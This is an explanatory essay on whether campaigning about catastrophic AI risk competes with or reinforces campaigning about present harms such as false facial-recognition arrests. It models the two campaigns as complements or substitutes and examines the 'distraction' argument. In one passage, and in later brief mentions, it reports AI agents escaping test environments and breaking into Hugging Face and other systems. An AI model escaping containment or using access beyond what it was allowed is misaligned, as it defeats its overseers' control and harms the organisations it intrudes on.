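# Future AI catastrophe and present algorithmic harm: do the two concerns compete or reinforce each other in advocacy?

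## What are the two concerns, and what would make them substitutes or complements?

Public advocacy about artificial intelligence (AI) has two main concerns. Some campaigners warn of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others campaign against present algorithmic harm, the harm that AI systems already in use do to people, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and misinformation. People who work mainly on catastrophe are usually called the AI safety community, and people who work mainly on present harm are usually called the AI ethics community.

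Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the relation between the two communities as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a similar list that includes talent. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to catastrophe leaves less for present harm, and the two camps have argued about it in public for years. Whether it is true depends on how voters, editors, donors and lawmakers behave, and on what "compete" means, since people use the word in several ways.

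### A false match and an escaped agent

In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, on an accusation of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, five hours from his home. Dillon had told them that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, gives his side of the story. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos through a facial recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his picture out of a line-up, and the police got a warrant based on those two pieces of evidence.

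Dillon's lawyers say the line-up was very weak evidence because a false match usually looks like the suspect, so the witness had to choose between an innocent lookalike and random faces. They also say the police withheld from the court that a worker had called the suspect a "regular" and that a search of number-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but only after Dillon had borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. He wants damages and a court order that makes the police change their policies, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026).

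The ACLU knows of 15 people in the United States this has happened to. Some fared worse than Dillon. Angela Lipps of Tennessee says in her own suit that she spent six months in jail over a bank theft in North Dakota, a state she had never visited (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*). Tests have repeatedly shown more false matches for people of colour, women, the old and the young, so this is a matter of discrimination as well as careless police work. The campaign has had some success in court. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a third such suit go ahead and held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

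Catastrophic risk has no such plaintiffs, so its campaigners point to incidents that they read as warnings. On 21 July 2026, the AI developer OpenAI disclosed that an agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one, had escaped its closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* adds that OpenAI's rival Anthropic soon reported three similar escapes by its own models. These incidents were computer intrusions, far short of catastrophe, but campaigners worry about the same behaviour in a more capable system. In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026), experts say that such systems are coming.

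The campaign on catastrophe is older than these incidents. In 2023 researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 70,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which goes further by calling for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Early signers included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The campaign has also included street protest. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people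 building the most powerful AI so worried...*, reports on researchers' fears that safety work is falling behind, and a photograph with the article shows a "Stop the AI Race" march through San Francisco on 11 July 2026.

Advocacy groups do not divide neatly between the two concerns. After the Hugging Face break-in, dozens of groups wrote to Congress to ask for an investigation. The signers included the Alliance for Secure AI, but also the consumer group Public Citizen, the progressive network Indivisible and an organisation called Climate Defenders. The Future of Life Institute lists lost civil liberties and human economic obsolescence alongside extinction among its reasons for opposing superintelligence. It is also working with Florida's state agencies on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for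 a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026).

Scholars are also cautious about the labels. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) states that it uses "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" for convenience. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that people have associated the phrase "AI safety" with catastrophe since it was coined, but argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and lesser harms.

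The terms for disaster are also used inconsistently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows prominent writers using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably, and proposes reserving "existential" mainly for human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead defines a catastrophe as a disaster humanity can recover from, and an existential disaster as one from which it can never fully recover. By that definition, a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove is existential even if everyone survives it. Under both definitions, existential risk is the extreme case of catastrophic risk. The choice between them matters to the dispute between the two camps because people who campaign against surveillance also fear a permanent police state.

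### Four differences under two words

Writers often sort the two concerns by time and call present harm "near-term" and catastrophe "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions then in use and found four separate differences packed into that pair of words:

- capabilities: does the problem come from AI as it is now, or does it need much more advanced systems?
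- impacts: do the consequences arrive at once, or far in the future?
- certainty: do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- extremity: does harm on any scale count, or mainly harm on a very large one?

Even a single author may define one concern by date and the other by technology. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. These definitions leave out a problem that today's systems cause but that takes forty years to do its damage.

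Prunkl and Whittlestone propose treating all four as scales and placing each problem on each scale. They worry about problems that fall between the two clusters. Injustice from algorithms in current use could become irreversible, and data-hungry applications are already changing what people regard as private. They place their own research in this gap because it covers the medium- to long-term effects of near- to medium-term AI. They place the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, firmly among those focused on current systems and immediate effects. The table applies the scales to the two cases above and to two others.

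| Problem | Capabilities it needs | When the harm comes | How certain it is | How large it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false face match leads to an arrest | Existing systems | Now | Documented | One person at a time |
| Scoring algorithms entrench inequality | Existing systems | Over decades | Plausible, extent unclear | Whole societies |
| An AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a company | Existing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) | Now | Documented | One company |
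| Humans permanently lose control to AI | More advanced systems | Unknown | Disputed | Everyone |

The false arrest fits the stereotype of a near-term problem and the loss of control fits that of a long-term one, but the other two problems fit neither. In 2020 most people would presumably have called an AI agent breaking out of its test a long-term problem, and six years later it was in the news. Time is a poor way to separate the concerns if the dividing line moves whenever a developer releases a stronger model.

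The bundling also produces arguments in which people don't address their actual disagreement. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important work on the risk is today and whether anyone can usefully do it.

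One suggestion is that people may choose between the concerns based on how certain a harm is and how extreme it would be, and that the tension between certainty and extremity is perhaps a central cause of the divide. The most extreme outcomes are mostly speculative. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2015 that he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, but the gap in capability behind that comparison has since narrowed. Moral views also matter. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on AI and social justice whatever the odds of catastrophe. Talk of extinction is unlikely to divert such a person, so if it does distract from present harms, it must do so by influencing people whose priorities are less settled, or institutions that allocate the limited resources both camps need.

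### Spillover and complementarity

If catastrophe campaigners make their subject famous, people who campaign against present harm could ask whether this helps or hurts them, and whether it raises or lowers the value of their own campaign. The answers can differ, but much of the debate treats these as the same question.

Let *c* be the amount of campaigning on catastrophe and *p* the amount on present harm. Let *R*(*c*, *p*) be a result that present-harm campaigners want, such as the chance that a bill passes. The spillover from catastrophe advocacy is the change in *R* when *c* rises and *p* stays as it is:

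spillover = ∂*R*/∂*c*

The simplest version of the distraction hypothesis is that this number is negative.

Complementarity concerns how the payoff from one campaign changes with the other. In the definition that Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, use for the activities of a firm, two activities are complements if the presence of one raises the marginal benefit of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that benefit. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, trace the idea in economics to Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and its modern form to Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. In symbols, complements have a positive cross-partial derivative:

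∂²*R*/∂*c*∂*p* > 0

For campaigns that are simply on (1) or off (0), the same test needs only subtraction:

*D* = *R*(1,1) − *R*(1,0) − *R*(0,1) + *R*(0,0)

If *D* is positive, the two campaigns gain more together than the sum of what each gains alone, so they are complements. If *D* is negative, they gain less together and are substitutes. If *D* is zero, they are independent, and neither affects how worthwhile the other is.

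Suppose a bill to restrict police use of facial recognition has a 10% chance of passing with no campaign. The catastrophe campaign alone raises that to 15%, perhaps because legislators grow warier of AI in general, and the present-harm campaign alone raises it to 25%. If the separate gains of 5 and 15 points simply added up, both campaigns together would give the bill a 30% chance. The campaigns are complements if the actual chance with both is higher than 30%, and substitutes if it is lower.

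| Chance with both campaigns | Gain from adding the catastrophe campaign to the other | Gain from adding the present-harm campaign to the other | *D* | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | +20 | +30 | +15 | Complements |
| 30% | +5 | +15 | 0 | Independent |
| 28% | +3 | +13 | −2 | Substitutes, though each still helps |
| 22% | −3 | +7 | −8 | Substitutes, and the catastrophe campaign does damage |

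At 28% the campaigns are substitutes, perhaps because they persuade some of the same legislators, but neither side has a reason to want the other silent. It is only at 22% that the catastrophe campaign reduces support for the bill, which is what critics usually mean by distraction. Campaigns can therefore be substitutes without one distracting from the other.

Two campaigns can also be complements when one of them hurts the bill. Suppose instead that the catastrophe campaign alone cuts the bill's chance from 10% to 4%, because legislators decide that face recognition is trivial. The present-harm campaign alone still gives 25%, and both together give 22%. *D* is then 22 − 4 − 25 + 10 = +3. By the economist's test these campaigns are complements, since the present-harm campaign adds 18 points when the other is running and only 15 on its own. The bill's supporters would still be better off if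 the catastrophe campaign stopped, because the bill's chance would rise from 22% to 25%.

Spillover can also run in only one direction. Catastrophe advocacy might help a bill on facial recognition while advocacy on facial recognition does nothing for a treaty on superintelligence. Complementarity is symmetric for any single result, so in the 45% case the presence of either campaign raises the other's gain by the same 15 points. But *D* for the facial recognition bill can't be used to infer *D* for the treaty.

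Evidence on complementarity is therefore hard to get. An experiment that shows one group an article about extinction and another group nothing measures only a spillover. Measuring *D* requires four groups: one that reads about extinction, one about present harm, one about both and one about neither. Real legislation seldom allows this comparison, because a bill goes through once, with whatever campaigns are running at the time.

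Whether the campaigns are substitutes or complements can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose the two together take the bill to 32%. In percentage points they are complements, since 32 exceeds the 30 expected from adding their separate effects. Many statistical models of votes and survey answers instead multiply odds. The catastrophe campaign alone multiplies the bill's odds by about 1.6 and the present-harm campaign alone by 3, so together they would take it to about 35% if they did not interact. On that scale they are substitutes, since 32% is lower. Percentage points are the relevant measure for anyone who simply wants the bill to pass, but it helps to check which scale a study used.

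Whether two activities are complements can depend on the setting as much as on the activities themselves. In business research, Porter and Siggelkow describe a clothing chain for which daily ordering makes daily delivery more valuable, but only if the shops have a system that tracks sales as they happen. Without that system, the two practices are not complements. By the same reasoning, two AI campaigns might be complements in a legislature that is drafting a broad AI law and substitutes in one that has time for only a single narrow bill.

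Ennen and Richter reviewed 73 empirical studies. The 44 that examined a few factors at a time gave mixed evidence for complementarity, while the 29 that compared whole systems of practices largely agreed that such systems paid off. They also found that the theory hardly predicts when complements will arise. Nearly all of this research concerns firms, and it gives the study of advocacy a clear definition of complements but little basis for predicting them.

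Then there is the money. So far *p* has stayed fixed while *c* rose, and in practice the same foundation might pay for both. If more catastrophe campaigning means less present-harm campaigning, the full effect on the result has two parts:

d*R*/d*c* = ∂*R*/∂*c* + (∂*R*/∂*p*) × (d*p*/d*c*)

The first term is the spillover, and the second is the loss from the campaigning that no longer happens. In the favourable case above, both campaigns together give the bill a 45% chance. But if the catastrophe campaign starts up by taking the present-harm campaign's whole budget, the bill's chance falls from 25% to 15%, even though the two campaigns would have been strong complements if both had been funded. Campaigns can help each other in the legislature while competing for donors' money, and people who report only one of these relations may be describing it correctly.

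### A smaller share of something larger

Even if catastrophe takes up a larger share of the discussion about AI, present harm isn't necessarily getting less attention, because the total amount of discussion may have grown. Arguments that catastrophe distracts from present harm often assume otherwise.

Suppose that AI gets 100 units of attention and present harm gets 60% of it, so its level (the absolute amount) is 60 units. Warnings about catastrophe then raise total attention to 150 units and reduce present harm's share to 45%. Its level rises to 0.45 × 150 = 67.5 units, even though its share has fallen. If total attention had risen to only 120 units, the same 45% share would have reduced the level from 60 to 0.45 × 120 = 54 units.

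The break-even point is easy to derive. Let *T* be the old total, *g* the factor by which it grows, *s*₀ the old share and *s*₁ the new one. The level holds steady when

*s*₁ × *g* × *T* = *s*₀ × *T*, so *g* = *s*₀/*s*₁

Here the ratio is 0.60/0.45, or about 1.33, so total attention to AI has to grow by a third to offset the fall in present harm's share. A larger fall would require more growth. If present harm's share dropped to 30%, total attention would have to double.

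A concern can be crowded out even if the attention it receives rises. Crowding out means that a rise in attention to one concern *causes* the other to receive less than it otherwise would have. Suppose attention to AI was going to reach 150 units anyway, because a billion people had started using chatbots, and present harm would have kept its 60% share. Present harm would then have had 90 units, so at 67.5 it has lost 22.5. If the warnings drew in all the extra attention, present harm would otherwise have stayed at 60 units, so it has gained 7.5. Newspaper coverage would be the same in both cases, so counting articles can measure levels and shares but can't identify the cause. That requires an experiment, or a sudden event with a clear before and after.

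### What one campaign could take from the other

Advocacy for one concern might take at least six things away from the other: worry, salience, news space, research, money and legislation. These are scarce in different ways, so whether the two concerns compete or reinforce each other may differ for each.

There is no obvious limit to how much people can worry. A person who learns to fear rogue AI can still fear a false arrest, and may come to distrust the whole technology. But a giant danger could also make an ordinary one look small.

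Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked, while salience is how high they rank it among all issues without a prompt. In the US poll that Hardin reports, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Because the poll asked about AI directly, it does not measure how many respondents would have raised the subject themselves, and AI ranks low among the issues voters name. Rankings are zero-sum, since only one issue can come first, but the issue that AI pushes down the list might be housing rather than another AI harm. If survey staff file every answer about AI under one heading, the two concerns rise together.

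The two concerns compete for news space on any given day, but that space can grow over a year. An editor with room for one AI story must choose between an escaped AI agent and a false arrest caused by an algorithm. If the escape leads the editor to hire an AI correspondent, the correspondent will need other stories in quieter weeks and may cover harms such as false arrests.

An hour that a researcher spends on one concern can't go to the other, but both fields can grow by recruiting more people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers from AI ethics and AI safety on how far they engage with the other field and combine its ideas with their own, and checked a sample of the scores by hand. They class 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they neither seriously engage with the other field's positions nor combine the two fields' ideas. The fields therefore mostly ignore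 each other in print, though they may still compete for the same students and grants.

Money seems to be the clearest case of competition, since a donor can't give the same dollar twice, but much depends on where the dollar would otherwise have gone. A philanthropist who would give to AI causes only to prevent extinction takes no money away from the ACLU, but a foundation with a fixed budget for "responsible AI" takes money away from groups like it each time it funds a catastrophe project.

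Both camps need legislators' limited committee time and limited willingness to fight the technology industry. But one statute can regulate both frontier models and facial recognition, whereas a dollar or a front-page slot given to one concern is unavailable to the other. Lawmakers can also trade one concern against the other by offering a safety rule for frontier models in exchange for preemption, a national law that overrides state or local laws on the same subject. If that law overrode state laws on discrimination and surveillance, people could lose existing protections without any drop in worry about present harm or in news coverage of it.

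## What is the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm?

Critics accused catastrophe campaigners of distracting people from present harm long before lawmakers had any AI bills to bargain over. In October 2016, the White House published a report on the future of AI. That week Crawford and Calo, two scholars who had helped organise the workshops behind the report, wrote in Nature that AI research had a blind spot. Hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI systems, but there was no agreed method for assessing their effects on people over time.

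One of Crawford and Calo's examples was software used by judges that wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white ones. Another was a program for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who needed further care. Public debate, however, focused on machines that might one day rule or destroy humanity. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the social effects of deployed systems and funders to pay for that work. They did not accuse anyone of raising the alarm about catastrophe to distract from present harm, and they considered thought experiments about the future a valuable way of responding to AI.

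The quarrel became much angrier in 2023. In March, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a temporary halt to AI development, and in May Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied that this was science fiction dressed up as science. Experts had been warning for years about harm that AI was already doing, and in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter called the focus on imagined risks a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction.

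*Nature*'s June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* sided with the critics and made two objections to doomsday talk. The first is that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The second is that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out. The first objection is only partly about distraction. If doomsday talk speeds up an arms race, it does direct damage, whether or not it also draws attention away from present harms.

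The argument returned in 2026. In May, the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" while they exploited workers and damaged the environment (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and more headlines about extinction followed. Marx (2026) replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru said that technology leaders market their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing faulty, unreliable systems.

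Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder complaint in November in an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that the focus on it leaves no room for a thousand other problems, starting with jobs. But at least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument.

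The target of the accusation has changed over these ten years. In 2016 critics objected to what researchers chose to study, in 2023 to who shaped public debate and regulation, and by 2026 largely to how companies sell themselves. Evidence that clears one of these groups may have no bearing on the others.

### The argument in premises

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the argument from the Nature editorial, Gebru's remarks at a 2023 conference and similar pieces:

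1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders aim their bills at AI that may come later.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harm that AI does today.
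3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing the real harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The paper examines whether each of the four effects happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harm.

Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year to reach $25.2 billion in 2023, but the paper finds no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because a startlingly good product would both attract investors and alarm researchers. Extra investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. Effect (a) is therefore unproven, though not shown to be false. A better test would be whether investment rises after a prominent warning in a month with no new model releases.

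On (b), the paper attributes executives' prominence in AI policy to their wealth and power. Executives were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they played down the dangers. The paper points out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement too. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 reply by Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who helped write the statement and collect signatures, adds that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

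Events since then have given (b) more support. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September 2026, weeks after the latest wave of extinction warnings. Executives setting voluntary standards for themselves is close to what the premise describes. It is unclear whether the warnings produced this deal or the government would have settled for voluntary standards anyway.

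The evidence against (c) was thin even in 2025. The paper cites Google's chief executive, who called biased and historically inaccurate output from the company's image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline, and whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company's apology after a scandal is weak evidence of what it chooses to talk about at other times. The alleged contract terms do suggest that OpenAI wanted less discussion of danger by its own staff.

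By September 2026 the pattern the critics describe was easier to see. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urge the Security Council to adopt international standards for AI development. However, the paper had allowed that such framing would distract if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that did not yet exist, and played down current harm. The Security Council met after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and an Australian health insurance portal, so the discussion was no longer only about hypothetical systems.

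For (d), the paper points to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. This is decent evidence that politicians had not abandoned present harm, but weaker evidence that concern about catastrophe took no attention away from it. The legislature has to pass a bill before a governor can veto it, so the catastrophe bill had already used up committee hearings and votes.

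Premise 2 seems to be the weakest part of the argument, since it assumes that attention and resources given to one concern are taken from the other. People who study how AI could destroy humanity end up discussing many smaller ways it could go wrong. Still, the paper concedes there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that does little good.

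The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, partly because interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. But this finding is about the level of interest, and as the example of 100 units of attention showed, a concern can be crowded out while its level rises. One of the paper's seven authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophe. The paper shows that the critics have not proved their case, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong.

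The reconstruction also covers only part of the dispute. Its four effects mostly concern companies and politicians, so someone could reject all four and still believe that the public can think about only one AI problem at a time. "Distraction" can refer to at least four different claims, about attention, motives, justice and remedies, and each needs its own evidence.

### Attention

The simplest claim is that attention is finite, so worry and news coverage about extinction take time and space away from present harm. In the magazine Noema in 2023, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested that public discussion concentrates on a few subjects because institutions, like individuals, have limited attention and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. They worried mainly that talk of extinction by AI would draw attention away from climate change, pandemics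 and nuclear war.

Their choice of examples suggests an obvious reply, that the attention may come from outside AI and not from campaigns against facial recognition. Many people who worry about catastrophe go further and say that fears about AI usually reinforce each other, because learning of one danger from a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem less frightening. They accept exceptions, especially in politics, where focus is limited. An opponent who hears five worries can rebut the least plausible and ignore the rest. A far-fetched scenario could then discredit a solid complaint about discrimination, even though there is enough attention for both.

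The claim that attention is finite is the easiest of the four to test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested it in survey experiments on readers' worries. But experiments on readers can't measure whether an editor drops a story about a wrongful arrest or a minister's staff stop returning a civil rights group's calls. Testing that would require records of what newsrooms and ministries did before and after a burst of warnings about catastrophe.

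### Motive

Gebru questions the motives behind talk of doom, which she says carries a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they do not. She argues that companies can then present themselves as the only safe hands, ask to police themselves, and escape liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises a related argument from a 2024 blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad. He argues that companies use the subject to look safety-minded while deflecting attention from the harm they do now. Political leaders benefit too, he adds, because a distant danger draws attention away from their failure to deal with current ones. He also faults the community that worries about existential risk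 for repeatedly pushing its policies ahead of efforts to address present harms.

The claim that AI companies profit from talk of doom is hard to reconcile with some executives' attempts to stop it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both made the distraction argument. Perhaps only the companies that want to be seen as the responsible ones gain from such talk, which is a narrower claim than the one critics usually make.

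This explanation of the companies' motives also risks explaining too much. In the podcast interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been turning up the rhetoric because of their coming share listings and the defence contracts they wanted. She then said that they were using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to list their shares. Both claims could be true at different times, but if the explanation fits whether or not the companies list, neither outcome is evidence for it.

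Both a proponent and a critic of extinction warnings think the industry's fears may be sincere. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction, told Democracy Now! in September 2026 that there were plenty of reasons to be cynical about the chief executives but that they really do fear losing control of the technology. The science writer Philip Ball is critical of the extinction story and thinks the industry imposed it on everyone else, but in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) he suspects that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth.

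Sincerity matters for deciding whom to trust, but it doesn't settle whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harm. A scientist's honest interview about extinction on the evening news takes up as many minutes as a dishonest one would. An insincere warning can also fail to distract, or even backfire, since a company that says its product might kill everyone invites regulators to inspect it. Leaked memos about a plan to change the subject would prove the motive, but not that the plan worked. A pattern in lobbying would be more useful evidence. Gebru's reading becomes much more plausible if the companies that warn most loudly about extinction also spend the most to defeat bills on discrimination or surveillance.

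### Justice

In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, argues that AI systems already put low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster at risk, and that some of them face a threat to their existence. Waiting to act until a danger also reaches the most privileged person in the world, she says, implies that the earlier threats did not matter. Her argument does not depend on whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm.

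This complaint is about whose suffering counts as an emergency, so it could be true even if every newspaper doubled its coverage of algorithmic discrimination, and experiments on readers can neither confirm nor refute it. The relevant evidence is historical. It includes whether the people and governments who moved quickly after the extinction warnings of 2023 had failed to act on years of documented complaints about biased algorithms, and whether they proposed to put those complaints off while they dealt with the larger danger.

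The argument applies fully to anyone who would put off dealing with present harm, but it has much less force against people who want action on both. Brauner and Chan say they want both. They describe how the Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Extinction is also hard to describe as mainly a problem for the privileged, since it would kill everyone Whittaker lists. Her point is better read as one about timing and respect than as a reason to think the larger danger is unimportant.

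### Remedies

The remaining claim is that talk of catastrophe leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies. A legislature that thinks of AI risk as a matter of very powerful models will write rules for them. Even if such a law were strict and well enforced, it could fail to cover the program that matched Robert Dillon's face to a stranger's, because face recognition doesn't need a frontier model. When Newsom vetoed California's catastrophe bill, he similarly said that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could prove just as disruptive.

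The choice of experts may add to the distraction. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters by technology leaders limit who counts as an expert. An official who asks only engineers about AI will probably hear about engineering problems but little about how welfare offices or police departments use the software.

Brauner and Chan reply that both kinds of harm have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. An American health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, and its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, although nobody intended it to. A far more capable AI system that pursued the wrong stand-in could do far more damage. Another shared cause is commercial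 pressure to release products before checking them properly.

The health care case is a good example, but a shared cause doesn't guarantee a shared remedy. The hospital could fix its problem by choosing a better measure of need, and engineers would learn little from that about keeping control of a superhuman machine. Testing the claim about remedies requires reading the statutes to see whom they cover, what triggers their duties and whether a person in Dillon's position could use them.

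The philosopher Huw Price makes a practical case for handling present harm and future catastrophe together. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) answered the Nature editorial within weeks, and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) developed that reply. Price argues that good regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risk, so ignoring either makes a regulator less effective. The two are also linked because decisions about technology today can restrict people's choices later. He admits that time and money are limited, but he thinks this favours handling the risks together, since separate communities tend to specialise inefficiently.

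That last step needs more support than Price gives it. Joint work saves effort when two groups would otherwise do the same thing twice, such as building a system for auditing AI companies. When they need different skills, meetings between them take time and may produce little. His argument is more convincing for regulators, who have to write one set of rules for one industry, than for campaigners.

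### The charge in reverse

People who fear catastrophe also accuse the other side of distraction. In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, compared the public's response to superintelligence with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people joke and bicker while a comet approaches. Gebru had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, and in May 2023 Hinton told CNN that her concerns were not as existentially serious as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. If they are right about the danger, a legislature that spends time on biased hiring software has less time to prevent something that would make biased hiring irrelevant.

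Price's principle gives this view a basis in risk management. It holds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. For a crew of seven, that is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives per flight. With eight billion lives at stake, the chance would have to be about 1 in 114 trillion to give the same expected loss.

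Almost any frightening story would meet a bar that low, as Price acknowledges. He replies that the experts who worry about AI give probabilities that are far from tiny. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Hinton called that "not unreasonable", according to Ball. Price also thinks that someone who wants to set the danger aside should bear a much heavier burden of proof than someone who wants to study it, just as a prosecutor bears a heavier burden than the defence.

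These arguments show that catastrophe deserves serious attention, but not that present harm should get less. The idea that extinction makes everything else moot is also weaker than it sounds. Let *q* be the chance of extinction within ten years. A law against biased hiring provides its full benefit in the years before any extinction, and its later benefits survive with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is 10%, the law keeps at least 90% of its later value. Even at 50%, it would keep half, so the risk of extinction would be a poor reason to drop the law.

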